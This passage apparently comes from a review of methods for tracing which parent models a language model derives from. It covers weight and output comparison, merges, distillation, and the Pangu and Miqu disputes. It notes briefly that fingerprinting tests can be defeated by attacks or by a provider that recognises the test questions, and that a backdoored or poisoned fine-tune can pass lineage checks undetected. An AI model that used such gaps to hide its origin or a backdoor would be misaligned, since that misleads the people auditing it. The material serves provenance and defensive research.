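Real fine-tunes change millions of weights in overlapping ways, so Bin Adil and Aamir calculate the parents' shares that best fit about 500,000 sampled weights. They tested this on merges whose makers had published the recipe. For Monarch-7B, which has three parents, the calculated shares were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, against published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added random noise.

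The calculation works only if the user supplies the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent and supplied its grandparents instead, the calculation gave one of them a 44% share, which reflected distant ancestry rather than which models were merged. Horwitz and colleagues avoid the problem by taking a merge's parents from its model card, which popular merging software fills in automatically. This works if the publisher is honest but doesn't protect against a false card.

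### Which changes hide a model's origin

The two approaches have different blind spots:

| Change to the model | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Can recover the shares if the candidates are known | Stemma's overall detection rate includes merges |
| Quantization | Usually finds the parent, but may confuse a 4-bit copy with a light fine-tune | Stemma's overall rate includes 8-bit and 4-bit copies |
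| Distillation | Can find the student's base model, but not the teacher | Stemma looks for the student's base model, not the teacher |
| Heavy retraining | Worked after 750 billion to 5.5 trillion more tokens | Can miss the link if behaviour has changed enough |

Distillation is the biggest gap in these checks. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights. Zhang and colleagues include distilled models among their related pairs, but they group one of these, a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers, with Mistral. These results therefore don't show that anyone can find a hidden teacher, such as the one that passed on its traits in the subliminal-learning experiments.

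Changes to a model's structure can also cause a tool to miss its lineage. SOLAR-10.7B was built by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for it. Zeng and colleagues' method can compare models with different numbers of layers, so one tool's failure to find a match doesn't prove that a model is independent.

Most of these tests assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprinting methods previously considered robust. The provider of a closed model could also recognise the test questions and change its answers. A match is therefore stronger evidence of shared lineage than a missing match is against it.

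### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published evidence that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and plotted the results from the first layer to the last. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927. By the group's own figures, unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7 and derived ones above 0.9.

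Huawei denied the accusation and said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend hardware, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy remained. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

Later research gives reason for caution about the 0.927. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) examined more than 110 pairs of models and found that this kind of measure doesn't cleanly separate independent models from models of different sizes in one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Those two share a design and a training process, but neither descends from the other. A similar curve may therefore reflect similar methods rather than copied weights. The evidence against Huawei justified an investigation but did not prove copying.

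Chen, Shang and Liu's own measure compares the overall size of the weights from layer to layer, and it separates the groups better. It could help defenders find models that have different parents but share training data, possibly including poisoned examples.

Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, with Llama 2-70B. The p-value was too small for the computer to represent, while two unrelated models of the same size had p-values of 0.54 and 0.57. This is strong evidence that Miqu descends from Llama 2.

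### What a recovered link is worth

Comparing weights is most useful after someone finds a flaw. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their test to find which of an organisation's models derive from a problematic one, so that the organisation can withdraw, retrain or strengthen them. In the recall example, each link had a 70% chance of being on record, so the chance of tracing the contract reader through three links was 34%. If weight comparisons correctly filled in 80% of the missing links, each link would have a 94% chance of being known (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8), and the chance of a complete chain would rise to 83% (0.94³). The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since one of the three links is a merge.

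A comparison can also expose a false `base_model` entry, if the weights have nothing in common with the declared parent's.

Confirming the parent doesn't show that either model is safe. The Heron family would pass every test in this section despite its backdoor. A very high similarity score doesn't mean that a model is a harmless copy, either. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool mistook Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, for a mere conversion because its similarity to the parent was 0.9998. Training had changed the weights very little, but a small change can be enough to add a skill or a backdoor.

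Recovered links also reveal little about datasets. A lineage test would give the same result for a Llama model fine-tuned on poisoned examples as for one fine-tuned on clean examples, because both descend from Llama. Identifying the parent can lead an investigator to its documentation, which may name the parent's training data, but the data used for later fine-tuning remains unknown.

One newer method uses training data, but only to establish whether one model descends from another. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) explains a test by Kuditipudi and colleagues that checks whether the probabilities a model gives to training examples follow the order in which another model saw them. The test still works after fine-tuning or averaging with other models, but the tester needs part of the original training order, which few developers publish.

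To trace datasets and teacher models, investigators still depend mostly on what developers disclose. *Model Maps* (2026) reconstructed the dependencies of 15 model families by hand from their technical reports. This is practical for a few influential base models, but not for the millions of other models on the hub.
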